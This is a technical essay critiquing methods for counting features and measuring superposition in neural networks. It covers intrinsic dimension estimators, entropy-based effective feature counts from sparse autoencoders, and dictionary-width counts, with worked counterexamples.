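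A common estimator of this kind, TwoNN, uses the distances T_1 and T_2 from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a small radius r grows as r^d, so the average of ln(T_2/T_1) is 1/d, and TwoNN estimates d as the inverse of that average. In high dimensions the two neighbours are almost equally far away, so the logarithm is small and the estimate is large.

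Even a perfect estimate would count the values that can vary near a given input, not the number of features. When one of the pentagon's features is active alone with a continuous strength, h lies on one of five rays, and the intrinsic dimension there is 1. When two features with non-collinear directions are active, it is 2, and more active features cannot raise it because h lies in a plane. In the toy model that Guo and colleagues trained, about 50 of 10,000 features are active on each input. If the layer is wide enough to keep the active directions linearly independent, the intrinsic dimension is about 50. Making the features sparser lowers the intrinsic dimension, even though sparsity makes superposition worthwhile.

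Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that these estimates do not track the intrinsic dimension. Most network layers are Lipschitz maps, which multiply distances by at most a fixed constant and so cannot raise the intrinsic dimension. In language models, the set of activation vectors has dimension zero, because finite token sequences form a countable set and therefore produce only countably many vectors.

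Schulte and Rügamer nevertheless found estimates that rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They took the activation vector at the last token of each of 10,000 WikiText prompts and used ratios of distances up to the 64th neighbour. The estimates rose because distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers, which pushes their ratios towards 1. For example, distances of 1 and 1.2 give a TwoNN estimate of 5.5, and adding 1 to both raises it to 10.5.

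The width was 4,096 throughout, so it could not explain the increase, and the average cosine between activation vectors hardly changed. The entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum, on which the effective rank is based, followed a curve very similar to that of the estimates. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the estimates describe how variance spreads over linear directions. Their evidence is only that the curves resemble each other, which they also found in image models. It seems to conflict with Ansuini and colleagues' report that linear estimates such as PCA did not reproduce their results, though the two teams may have summarised the spectrum differently.

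The theorems also concern distances that shrink to zero, whereas the estimators use neighbours at a finite distance. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives an example in which stretching one coordinate of a surface by a large factor lowers the measured dimension to one, although the surface's true dimension is unchanged. A later layer that undid the stretching would raise the estimate without adding a dimension. The estimates can therefore reflect a layer's geometry at the scale of the data, but they do not measure the number of features.

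### Does the ceiling apply to SAE codes?

One could also compute the K-by-K covariance matrix of an SAE's latent values z and count its significant eigenvalues. Bereska and colleagues reject this in an appendix, arguing that expanding m numbers into K still gives a covariance matrix of rank at most m.

A linear expansion cannot increase the rank of the activation covariance. If z = W_in h + b_in and C is the covariance of h, then Cov(z) = W_in C W_in^T, whose rank is at most that of C. But the SAE that Bereska and colleagues define applies a ReLU after this step, so the formula no longer holds.

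The pentagon, which has two neurons, is a counterexample. Let the encoder be W^T with a bias of −0.5 for every latent, and let there be six equally likely inputs. In five of them, a different one of the five features is active alone with value 1, and in the sixth no feature is active.

- Before the ReLU, latent k has the value w_k·h − 0.5. The covariance matrix of the five values has rank 2, as the linear formula requires.
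- After the ReLU, an input with feature k active gives 0.5 for latent k and 0 for the other four, because the largest of their inner products is 0.309. The input with no active feature gives five zeros.

The covariance matrix of these codes has four eigenvalues of 1/24 and one of 1/144. Its rank is 5 and its participation ratio is 4.31, both above the layer's width of 2. The claim also fails without the bias, since the rank is still 5. The ceiling of m does apply to the SAE's reconstruction Dz, which is a vector of m numbers.

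Because of this error, Bereska and colleagues abandoned a potentially useful method. They had tried to use the eigenvalues to find latents that always fire together, which are probably fragments of one feature. In the example, adding an exact copy of one latent raises the number of latents to 6 but leaves the rank at 5. The rank argument is therefore no reason to abandon the method, though this doesn't show that the method works on a trained SAE. Unequal variances and correlations would still lower the participation ratio of the codes, which could be at most K. The error doesn't affect the measure that Bereska and colleagues adopted instead, which is based on the entropy of activity across latents and doesn't use the covariance matrix.

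### A denominator for features per dimension

These measures can estimate how many dimensions a layer uses, but they cannot count the features in superposition. For the pentagon of five features in a layer of width three, the participation ratio of the activations is 2. Dividing the number of features by this ratio instead of the width gives 5/2 features per dimension rather than 5/3. A little noise also barely changes the participation ratio. For example, variances of 2.5, 2.5 and 0.01 give a rank of 3 but a participation ratio of 2.01.

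*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* finds that the participation ratio is highly biased in small samples and proposes a corrected estimator. For Gaussian activations with a true participation ratio of d, the ratio measured on S inputs is roughly 1/(1/d + 1/S). A layer with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions would therefore have a measured ratio of only about 800 on 1,000 inputs, which would inflate the estimated features per dimension about fivefold.

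With this denominator, a ratio above 1 no longer implies superposition. Three independent features with variances 4, 1 and 1 along orthogonal directions have a participation ratio of 2, so the result is 1.5 features per dimension with no overlap at all. Counting the features with the same weighting solves this. Let v_i = Var(f_i) ||w_i||² be the variance that feature i contributes to the activations, and use the participation ratio of the v_i as the numerator. If the features are uncorrelated, the two participation ratios have the same total variance, which cancels, and the quotient is

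tr(C²) / Σ_i v_i² = 1 + Σ_{i≠j} Var(f_i) Var(f_j) (w_i·w_j)² / Σ_i v_i².

It equals 1 when no two varying features overlap, and 2.5 for the pentagon. Unlike the participation ratio of squared column norms, it doesn't change if we change a feature's units. However, computing it requires the features' directions and variances. It also responds to any overlap, even between linearly independent directions. For example, three such directions, each 60° from the others, give 1.5. Correlated features can raise it without overlapping. Three orthogonal features with equal variance and pairwise correlations of 0.5 also give 1.5.

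## Effective feature counts from the entropy of sparse codes

An SAE estimates feature directions and also records how active each latent is. A plain count of latents would mostly return K, so Bereska and colleagues weight each latent by its activity. A latent that hardly ever fires then adds almost nothing to the count.

### From activations to ψ

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect activation vectors from one layer and train an SAE on them.
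2. Run the SAE on many samples and add up each latent's activation, A_k = Σ_s |z_k(s)|.
3. Divide by the total to get shares, p_k = A_k / Σ_j A_j.
4. Compute the entropy H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k and the effective feature count F = exp(H(p)).
5. Divide by the layer's width to get ψ = F/m.

Bereska and colleagues usually set K to four times m and the L1 coefficient λ to 0.1. Their encoder is the transpose of the decoder, which has no bias. In convolutional networks, they treat each position in the image as a separate sample, so m is the number of channels.

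F lies between 1 and the number of latents that ever fire, and reaches that upper limit only when all of them have equal shares. If F exceeds m, more than m latents are active, and their directions in the SAE cannot all be orthogonal, though the layer's own features may be. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two features along its axes, and each takes positive and negative values equally often. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the SAE needs four latents, one for each end of each axis. If all four are used equally, F is 4 and ψ is 2. We cannot tell from the activations whether this count is wrong, because four non-negative features in two antipodal pairs would produce the same vectors if the features in a pair never fired together.

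### Hill numbers

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the species in a habitat where a few are common and many are rare. They use a family of counts called Hill numbers,

D_q = (Σ_k p_k^q)^(1/(1−q)),

where the order q controls how much weight the common species get. At order 0, every species present counts as one. At order 2 the formula becomes 1/Σ p_k², the participation ratio of the shares. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is exp(H(p)), so F is the Hill number of order 1. If k latents have equal shares and the rest are silent, every order gives k. Otherwise the count falls as q rises.

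For the pentagon, suppose the SAE has found all five directions and has one latent for each. The table gives three patterns of use.

| Shares of total activation | Order 0: active latents | Order 1: F | Order 2: participation ratio | ψ = F/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for all five | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.24 for four, 0.04 for one | 5 | 4.48 | 4.31 | 2.24 |
| 0.9 for one, 0.025 for four | 5 | 1.59 | 1.23 | 0.80 |

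When the shares are most uneven, ψ is below 1, which Bereska and colleagues interpret as no superposition, even though the five directions overlap exactly as before.

They argue that order 1 is the right choice because a list of axioms singles out Shannon entropy, but most of the listed properties hold for every Hill number of positive order. All of these numbers are continuous, are largest when the shares are equal, and multiply when we combine two independent distributions. Order 1 differs from the others in its link to code length and in its grouping rule: if a latent with share p splits into two equal halves, F grows by a factor of 2^p. For example, splitting one of the pentagon's five equal latents raises F from 5 to 5.74.

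Adding a feature does not always raise F, contrary to another property on the list. Suppose each of the pentagon's features is active on 1% of inputs with value 1, and the layer also has a third dimension that always holds the value 0.45. Without a decoder bias, the SAE needs a latent to represent this constant. The new latent accounts for 90% of the total activation, and F falls from 5 to 1.63, even though the constant carries no information about the input.

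### The fewest neurons

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as "the minimum number of neurons needed for interference-free encoding". This implies that a layer with at least F neurons could transmit the features without loss and that the features would interfere in any narrower layer, but both implications have counterexamples.

If "interference-free" means that the directions are orthogonal, F can underestimate the number of neurons needed. The pentagon's five non-zero directions need five dimensions to be orthogonal, even if the network rarely uses four of them. With a share of 0.9 for one feature and 0.025 for each of the others, F is 1.59, which would imply that two neurons are enough.

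F can also be too high if the phrase means that a decoder makes no errors. Shi and colleagues describe three non-negative features stored along directions 120° apart in a plane. When exactly one feature is active, its readout is exact and the other two are negative, so a ReLU recovers all three values, however strong the active feature is. If the features are used equally, F is 3, but two neurons are enough.

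The number of neurons needed also depends on which features are active together, and summing each latent over samples discards this information. Suppose two sets of five features each have equal shares of 0.2, so F is 5 for both. In the first set, exactly one feature is active on each input. In the second, all five are active on every input and vary independently. Two neurons can transmit the first set without error, but the second needs five if the decoder is linear.

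F also doesn't depend on the angles between the decoder's columns. If we put the pentagon in a layer with five neurons and leave three dimensions empty, F is 5 and ψ is 1. Five equally used orthogonal features would give the same values.

### What the source-coding theorem covers

Bereska and colleagues derive their interpretation from Shannon's source-coding theorem, which they take to mean that a distribution with entropy H(p) can be compressed without loss to exp(H(p)) equally used channels. For a source that emits one symbol at a time, drawn from p, the theorem gives the average number of bits needed per symbol in a long message, which is the entropy in base 2. There are about exp(L·H(p)) typical messages of length L, so the source is as unpredictable as one that draws uniformly from an alphabet of F = exp(H(p)) symbols.

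Fewer than F neurons can encode an alphabet of F symbols. If five symbols are equally likely, each carries 2.32 bits, which three on/off neurons or one neuron with five distinguishable levels can transmit. An alphabet of a thousand symbols needs ten on/off neurons.

The shares in p become probabilities if we pick one unit of activation at random from the whole data set and treat the latent it belongs to as the symbol. But a layer must transmit the values of all its features on each input at once. For independent features that are either 0 or 1, the information in those values depends on how often the features are active. Five such features carry 5 bits per input if each is active half the time and 0.4 bits if each is active 1% of the time, but F is 5 in both cases.

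Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, apply entropy to the full set of feature values. They consider independent features that are zero with probability S, and let B be the entropy in bits of a feature's value when it is not zero. Describing one feature takes h(S) bits to say whether it is zero, where h(S) = −S log₂ S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S), and B bits for its value on the fraction 1 − S of inputs where it isn't. If each neuron can also carry B bits, the number of neurons needed per feature is

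R = 1 − S + h(S)/B.

With 16 bits per neuron, R is 0.015 at a sparsity of 0.99, or about 66 features per dimension. At a sparsity of 0.5, there are 1.8 features per dimension. Unlike F, R depends on the sparsity and the neurons' precision. Marshall and Kirchner report that the formula fits the toy-model curve of dimensions per feature well, except on its flat stretches. But R is a limit for the best possible code with any decoder, and they expect codes near that limit to be very hard to interpret.

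Shi and colleagues separate dimensions from bits for similar reasons. Specifying which k of n features are active takes on the order of k log₂(n/k) bits, and their limit on how many vectors a finite-precision layer can distinguish does not depend on how the feature directions are arranged. Bereska and colleagues, in discussing their limitations, describe F as the effective alphabet size of the network's internal communication. This description is closer to what the theorem supports than calling F a number of neurons.

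### Activation as a budget

F might still be a good summary of how a network uses its features if a latent's share of activation reflects its importance. The argument that it does relies on the L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation, whichever latent it belongs to. Latent k's share of activation, p_k, is therefore also its share of the total penalty. Bereska and colleagues call this total the representational budget and argue that a latent has to improve the reconstruction enough to offset its penalty.

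They add that the optimal |z_k| is proportional to the latent's marginal contribution to the reconstruction, and print the condition as

|z_k| = (1/λ) |d_k·r_k|,

where d_k is the latent's decoder column and r_k is the part of h that the other latents leave unexplained. This does not follow from the SAE's loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus the penalty. If d_k has unit length and z_k is positive, setting the derivative with respect to z_k to zero gives

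z_k = d_k·r_k − λ/2.

The penalty subtracts a constant instead of dividing by λ, so it takes proportionally more from weak latents. For example, let two latents have orthogonal directions, with d_k·r_k equal to 1 and 0.1, and let λ be 0.1. Their activations are 0.95 and 0.05, so the weaker one has 5% of the total, compared with 9% under the printed formula. Its contribution to the reconstruction is smaller than either figure, as it accounts for only 0.75% of the reduction in squared error. The share measures what a latent costs, which need not be proportional to what it contributes. (An SAE's encoder also computes z in a single step and only approximates this optimum.)

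The budget is also a property of the SAE. The network's training puts no penalty on z, and its later layers may depend heavily on a feature that activates weakly and rarely.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that their framework could also work with other SAEs, such as TopK SAEs. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero. We can still compute F from its activations, but the argument for weighting latents by activation strength no longer applies, because a weak latent takes up one of the k places just as a strong one does. The corresponding measure would be each latent's share of the places, which can give a different count. If one latent fires on 90% of inputs with strength 0.1 and another on 10% with strength 0.9, their activation shares are equal and F is 2. Their shares of the places are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 1.38.

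The measure also needs a fixed scale for each latent. If we multiply one latent's activations by 36 and divide its decoder column by 36, every reconstruction stays the same. But for the pentagon with equal use, that latent's share rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the other four shares fall from 0.2 to 0.025 each, and F drops from 5 to 1.59. The usual unit-length constraint on decoder columns prevents this. If the columns have different lengths, we can replace z_k with z_k ||d_k||, the length of what latent k adds to the reconstruction.

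Even with a fixed scale, F describes the network only if latents correspond one-to-one to features. Bereska and colleagues list the ways this can fail. An SAE can split one feature into several latents, which raises F, or merge several features into one latent, which lowers it. It can also learn latents that play no part in the computation, or miss features that do. Bereska and colleagues also assume that features contribute independently, so two latents that always fire together count as two.

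### Dropout

Bereska and colleagues used F to study dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction of neurons at each step. Marshall and Kirchner had argued that dropout encourages redundant codes. If each layer erases a fraction q of its neurons and the code has no redundancy, only about (1 − q)^N of the original capacity survives N layers. A code that can correct errors keeps about 1 − q of the original capacity for any number of layers. Such a code spreads each feature over several neurons, which makes neurons more polysemantic.

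Bereska and colleagues tested whether F also rises by training networks on three parity tasks at once. Each input has twelve data bits, four per task, and three numbers that indicate the active task. The network must determine whether the number of ones among that task's four bits is odd or even. Each network had one hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons and a dropout rate between 0 and 0.9. The team used five random seeds and trained three SAEs for each configuration.

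F fell steadily, by up to 50%, as dropout increased. The drop was sharp in narrow networks and smaller in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues propose that redundant copies use up capacity, so the network loses its less important features. A fall in F is compatible with more polysemantic neurons, because a feature spread over ten neurons still has one direction and, ideally, one latent.

Marshall and Kirchner found that the eigenvalues of an image autoencoder's activation covariance generally fell off faster with more dropout, so the variance was concentrated in fewer linear dimensions. Redundancy should produce this pattern, but we cannot tell from a covariance spectrum how many features the layer represents.

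The fall in F has other possible causes. Accuracy fell too, so some networks may have had fewer features because they had not learned all of the tasks. The SAE's penalty could also contribute. It reduces every active latent by λ/2 regardless of strength, so at the same λ, more weak latents are set to zero in a network with smaller activations. If dropout changed the size of the activations, F could fall without a change in the number of features. Repeating the measurement with activations rescaled to a common size would test this.

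### Grokking

The second experiment followed one network through grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new examples correctly. The network was trained to compute (a + b) mod 53 on 40% of all possible pairs and tested on the other 60%. It turned each number into a vector of length 12 and combined the two vectors in a hidden layer of 48 neurons. Training lasted 25,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 250 steps.

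Bereska and colleagues compared F with the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex a network's solution is. They estimated the coefficient by sampling weights near the trained ones. It rose early in training and then declined smoothly, whereas F dropped sharply just as the network began to generalise. They suggest that the network uses many superposed features as a lookup table during memorisation, then replaces them with a compact representation of the arithmetic rule.

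Across checkpoints, F and the learning coefficient had a correlation of 0.908, with a reported p-value below 0.001. All the checkpoints come from a single run, so neighbouring checkpoints are not independent observations, and any two quantities that decline over training will be correlated. The timing of the drop is the more interesting result, but it needs to be tested on more seeds.

F can also drop without the network discarding any features. In the pentagon, F falls from 5 to 1.59 when one feature comes to dominate, though the network still represents all five. If the network replaced its lookup table, the number of latents that ever fire should fall too, unless the old ones remain weakly active. Reporting the order-0 and order-2 counts at each checkpoint would help distinguish lost features from uneven use, and the overlaps between decoder columns would show whether superposition had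 decreased.

### Comparing values of F

Bereska and colleagues advise against reading F as a literal number of features. Its value changes with the SAE's size, penalty and initialisation, and under a weak penalty it kept growing as the dictionary grew. They argue that changing the SAE settings shifts all the measurements systematically, so they recommend comparing networks measured with identical settings. They think absolute values may be meaningful only for small algorithmic tasks with tight limits on what the network can represent.

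Comparing F between two networks removes an error only if the error affects both equally, and using the same SAE settings doesn't guarantee that. For example, a λ of 0.1 is a heavier penalty for a network whose activations are half as large. An SAE may also reconstruct one network's activations well and miss much of the other's, so that the difference in F partly reflects the SAE. The comparison is more convincing if the reconstruction errors are similar and the difference persists over a range of penalties and dictionary sizes.

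The order of the Hill number can decide which network ranks higher. Suppose one network's SAE has five latents with equal shares of the activation, and another's has one latent with half the activation and fifty that split the other half equally. F is 5 for the first and 14.1 for the second, but the participation ratios are 5 and 3.9, so the ranking reverses. If one network has the higher count at every order, the comparison at least doesn't depend on how much weight rare latents get.

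## Counting features by the size of a learned dictionary

The entropy-based count F gives rare latents little weight. A simpler method counts every latent that fires. If a layer of width m represented only m features, an SAE with more than m latents should run out of features to learn. We can therefore train wider and wider SAEs, count the latents that fire on real inputs and have a recognisable meaning, and divide by m. For the pentagon, this gives 5/2 if the SAE learns exactly one latent per direction. The method fails if an SAE can use extra latents without finding more features.

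### Nominal width, live latents and distinct features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model with a single 512-neuron layer between its attention heads and its output. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from this layer, with widths from 512 to 131,072 latents, or 1 to 256 per neuron. The researchers chose these ratios. For the SAE they analysed most closely, the number of latents counted depends on how rarely a latent may fire and still be included.

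| Latents counted | Number | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4,096 | 8.0 |
| Those that fired at least once in 100 million examples | 3,928 | 7.7 |
| Those that fired on at least one example in a million | 3,636 | 7.1 |

A latent that never fires is dead, and the others are live. To check whether the live latents were meaningful, one member of the team scored a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the team found latents that scored above 8 quite interpretable. This suggests that most of the live latents would be rated quite interpretable.

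Latents can pass an evaluation without reflecting anything the network has learned. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the result, many of its latents each responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Shi and colleagues cite a similar result from 2026, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

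Live latents may also duplicate one another. In a replication published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one input in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired together on one input. Their decoder columns differed, so comparing decoder directions would not have revealed the duplication.

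*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with three SAEs trained on the middle layer. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The widest SAE has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Anthropic did not disclose the layer's width, so nobody outside the company can compute the ratio of latents to dimensions. A guess of about 12,000 in the post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* would give the widest SAE 2,833 latents per dimension, or about 980 if only live latents are counted.

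The share of dead latents may have grown because the SAE was running out of features, or because of the training procedure or the test. The team expected better training to leave fewer latents dead. They also tested on only 10 million tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in 100 million would have a 90% chance of looking dead.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 in the same year, and Bereska and colleagues describe the results as similar. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites the OpenAI team's finding that the number of dead latents starts to rise once an SAE passes a certain width.

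### Feature splitting

Wider SAEs often replace one latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found this for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three latents, one fires mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The split between letters and digits probably comes from the tokeniser, which merges adjacent digits into one token, so the token after a single-digit token cannot start with a digit. Accordingly, the digit latent raises the scores of digit tokens much less than the letter latent does. In this case the wider SAE found a distinction that affects the model's predictions.

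Other splits are harder to justify. One of the larger SAEs had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The network might represent "the" and the subject of the text separately, with the sparsity penalty pushing the SAE to learn a latent for each combination. Bricken and colleagues think the network itself represents some of the combinations. The network's output scores are roughly a sum of contributions from active features, so separate features for "the" and physics could only add a preference for nouns to a preference for physics words. A joint feature could predict nouns common in physics more precisely.

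The penalty can inflate the count even when a layer stores only two orthogonal features. For example, a layer with two dimensions might store features A and B along its axes, each either 0 or 1. Two latents can reconstruct every input, but an SAE with three latents can use one for A alone, one for B alone and a third, pointing halfway between the axes, for both together. When both features are active, the two-latent code has a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. The combined latent reconstructs the same input equally well with an activation of √2, the length of the activation vector, so the penalty is lower. Counting latents then gives 1.5 features per dimension, although the layer has no superposition.

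### Feature absorption

A second distortion can occur when one feature implies another. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the example of animals and birds. Suppose a layer represents "animal" along (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a bird, so a bird's activation vector is (1, 1). An SAE can learn one latent for birds, pointing along (1, 1), and another for animals that are not birds. A bird then activates one latent instead of two, and the total activation again falls from 2 to √2. The latent that seems to represent "animal" does not activate for birds because the bird latent already includes the animal direction. Chanin and colleagues, who studied this pattern in 2024, call it feature absorption.

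Bricken and colleagues had already described a case that fits. Their Arabic-script latent failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent specific to Arabic script fired on exactly those examples.

In the bird example the count is still two, but the original features are orthogonal, while the two latents are 45° apart, with a cosine of 0.71. Measuring overlap from the decoder columns would therefore suggest superposition where there is none.

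Absorption can also lower the count. Suppose the layer represents "animal" and ten mutually exclusive kinds of animal, and every animal in the data belongs to one of these kinds. The SAE can reconstruct all the activation vectors with one latent per kind and none for "animal", which gives a count of ten when the layer has eleven features. Splitting a feature into several latents raises the count, so when both happen, the count can be too high or too low.

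Bereska and colleagues use the same weights for the encoder and decoder partly because this can prevent absorption. In the bird example, an animal latent with an encoder direction of (1, −1) gives 0 for birds and 1 for other animals. If its encoder has to point in the same direction as its decoder, (1, 0), it gives 1 for both.

### The sparse-parity test

If splitting continued without limit, the count would keep rising with the width of the SAE, much as the measured length of a coastline grows with a shorter ruler. Bereska and colleagues used this comparison to motivate a test on the three parity tasks from their dropout experiment. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons, then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents (0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons) and L1 coefficients λ from 0.01 to 10.

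With the penalty λ at 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the SAE grew. At 0.01, the count was still rising at the largest width, and at 10, the penalty suppressed the features. Bereska and colleagues conclude that with a suitable penalty, the measure reflects the network's own structure, and that the growth at 0.01 comes from the SAE splitting features into spurious parts.

The number of possible inputs cannot explain the plateau. Twelve data bits and a choice of three tasks give 3 × 2¹² = 12,288 possible inputs, and the count could keep rising until every input had its own latent, but the widest SAE had only 1,024 latents.

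The penalty could be causing the plateau. It lowers every active latent by λ/2, so a pattern that would need an activation below λ/2 gets no latent. This cutoff is 0.05 for a λ of 0.1 and 0.005 for a λ of 0.01, so the weaker penalty allows latents for patterns ten times fainter. Some of these may be fragments of larger features, and others may be weak features that the network uses. We can't tell which from the count. Calling 0.1 the suitable value because it produces a plateau assumes that the plateau reflects the true number of features.

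A plateau that reflects a property of the network should stay at the same height over a range of penalties. It should also reappear, with roughly the same latents, after retraining with different seeds. The suppression at a penalty of 10 shows that the height depends on the penalty, at least at the upper end.

The test also used F, which can level off while the number of live latents keeps growing. Suppose 100 latents share 99% of the activation equally and another 900 share the remaining 1%. There are 1,000 live latents, but F is only 108. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues found 21,000 live latents and an F of 5,600.

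### Curved families of features

Splitting has no natural stopping point if a feature can vary continuously in more than one dimension. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* using points on a circle in a plane. Although two coordinates describe every point, adding latents to SAEs trained on these points with an L1 penalty kept lowering the loss until there were dozens of latents. Each latent fired on a short arc and the arcs together covered the circle, an arrangement Michaud et al. call tiling.

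A dictionary with 24 latents gives a count of 12 features per dimension, though the data need only two numbers. An SAE with five latents could learn the same five directions for the circle as for the pentagon, and we could not then tell from its decoder whether the layer stores five sparse features or one angle. The layer's activations would differ, because the pentagon's vectors lie on one of five rays whenever a single feature is active, while the circle's points take every angle.

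To see what tiling would do to a large SAE, Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing K latents among features. Feature i is active with probability p_i, and giving it n_i latents leaves a loss of L_i(n_i) when it is active. The SAE should minimise

Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), subject to Σ_i n_i = K.

They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features lie in orthogonal subspaces, so the model contains no superposition between features. They also assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and the SAE finds the K most common features. If every feature is a curved family whose loss falls as n^(−β), there are two regimes:

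- When β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to K.
- When β is less than α, it grows only as K^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that correspond to a new feature tends to zero.

A single curved family can cause the second outcome. In one simulation with α equal to 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a curved family and left the rest as single directions. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

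We can reproduce this figure by comparing how much one more latent lowers the loss when it is used for the common feature or for a new one. If the common feature already has n latents, another lowers its loss by about βn^(−(1+β)), relative to its frequency. Using the latent for the i-th feature instead removes a loss of i^(−1.5) on the same scale. With β = 0.05 and n close to 100 million, the two reductions are equal when i is about 2.9 million. For smaller i, learning the new feature lowers the loss more than tiling the common one more finely, and for larger i the reverse is true.

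The total loss falls as a power of K in both regimes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that the loss of its SAEs fell roughly as a power law in the compute budget, but we would expect such a smooth curve whether the added latents capture new features or tile old ones.

Michaud and colleagues do not settle which regime real SAEs are in, because neither α nor β is known. The estimate of β depends heavily on the shape of the feature family. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. They consider this case more realistic because features in real networks vary in strength, and they think it is probably the best argument that tiling is not a serious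 problem. A family like this would still inflate the count, but only by a factor of two.

To estimate α, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They ranked each SAE's latents by how often they fire and measured how quickly the frequency falls with rank. The slopes were −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000, from which they inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope equals −(1+α), so α would be between −0.43 and −0.26. A negative α is outside the range they assume, but the same allocation argument then puts the SAEs in the regime where the number of features found keeps pace with K. The evidence for that regime is weak, because tiling alone would flatten the slope by dividing a common feature's activity among many rarer latents.

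The angles between latents are a more direct check, because latents that tile a circle finely have close neighbours. In the Gemma SAEs, Michaud and colleagues found that neighbouring decoder columns were more similar than random ones, but few were nearly identical. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined further, all of these neighbours were dead. SAEs trained on the image model Inception-v1 had a larger share of near-identical latents, which could be tiling or duplication.

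This check works better for circles than for families with more dimensions. Among 10,000 random directions in eight dimensions, the cosine between nearest neighbours is typically only about 0.94, so thousands of latents could share one family without their cosines exceeding a threshold of 0.97.

### Description length as a rule for choosing the width

Choosing the SAE by its sparsity alone leads to ever wider dictionaries, in the extreme with one latent for every activation vector in the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a rule that penalises width. They treat the SAE as a code for sending activation vectors to someone who already has the decoder. For each input, the sender has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. If L0 of the K latents are active and each value takes B bits, the message takes at most about

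L0 × (B + log₂ K) bits.

A wider SAE usually needs fewer active latents, but identifying each one takes more bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on average. At 7 bits per value, describing the active latents takes 1,405 bits. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, so the total falls only if the average number of active latents drops below about 62.

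Sending the layer's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. The reported length for the extreme of one latent per possible sequence of 128 tokens is 13,993 bits, but this figure multiplies B by log₂ K. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest message, but it is the only one of the three that loses information, as it explains 93% of the variance.

To choose a width, one fixes an acceptable reconstruction error, trains SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet it, rounds their activations as coarsely as the error allows, and selects the SAE with the shortest code. When Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, the selected SAE had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Wider and sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits, and the densest SAEs had latents that resembled small, hard-to-interpret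 fragments.

This is a reasonable way to choose a useful SAE, but the selected width may not equal the number of features. In the example with A and B, suppose each is active on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, two latents take 0.938 bits per input and three take 0.954, so the rule correctly selects two. If they are active together on 5% of inputs, two latents still take 0.938 bits but three take 0.859, so the rule selects three, even though the layer still stores A and B along two orthogonal axes.

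The rule also doesn't prevent tiling. If 512 latents are spaced evenly around a circle and one is active at a time, always at the same strength, naming the active latent takes 9 bits. An SAE with four latents, two per axis, describes the point about as precisely with two active latents, but this takes 2 × (7 + 2) = 18 bits, because each active latent needs 7 bits for its strength and 2 bits to name it. The shorter description implies 256 features per dimension.

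The answer also depends on how much reconstruction error is acceptable, because a stricter limit can justify more latents. A short code also may not be interpretable. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to use total information to judge their SAEs, but found it did not generally track interpretability or sparsity. SAEs with hundreds of active latents per input could have less total information than sparser SAEs with larger reconstruction error.

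### Whether the width bounds the number of features

A dictionary can have more live latents than there are features, so the number of live latents is not a lower bound on the number of features. For example, two orthogonal features can occupy three latents, and one circular feature can occupy dozens. Methods such as stitching and meta-SAEs can help show which latents in a wide SAE are new and which recombine others.

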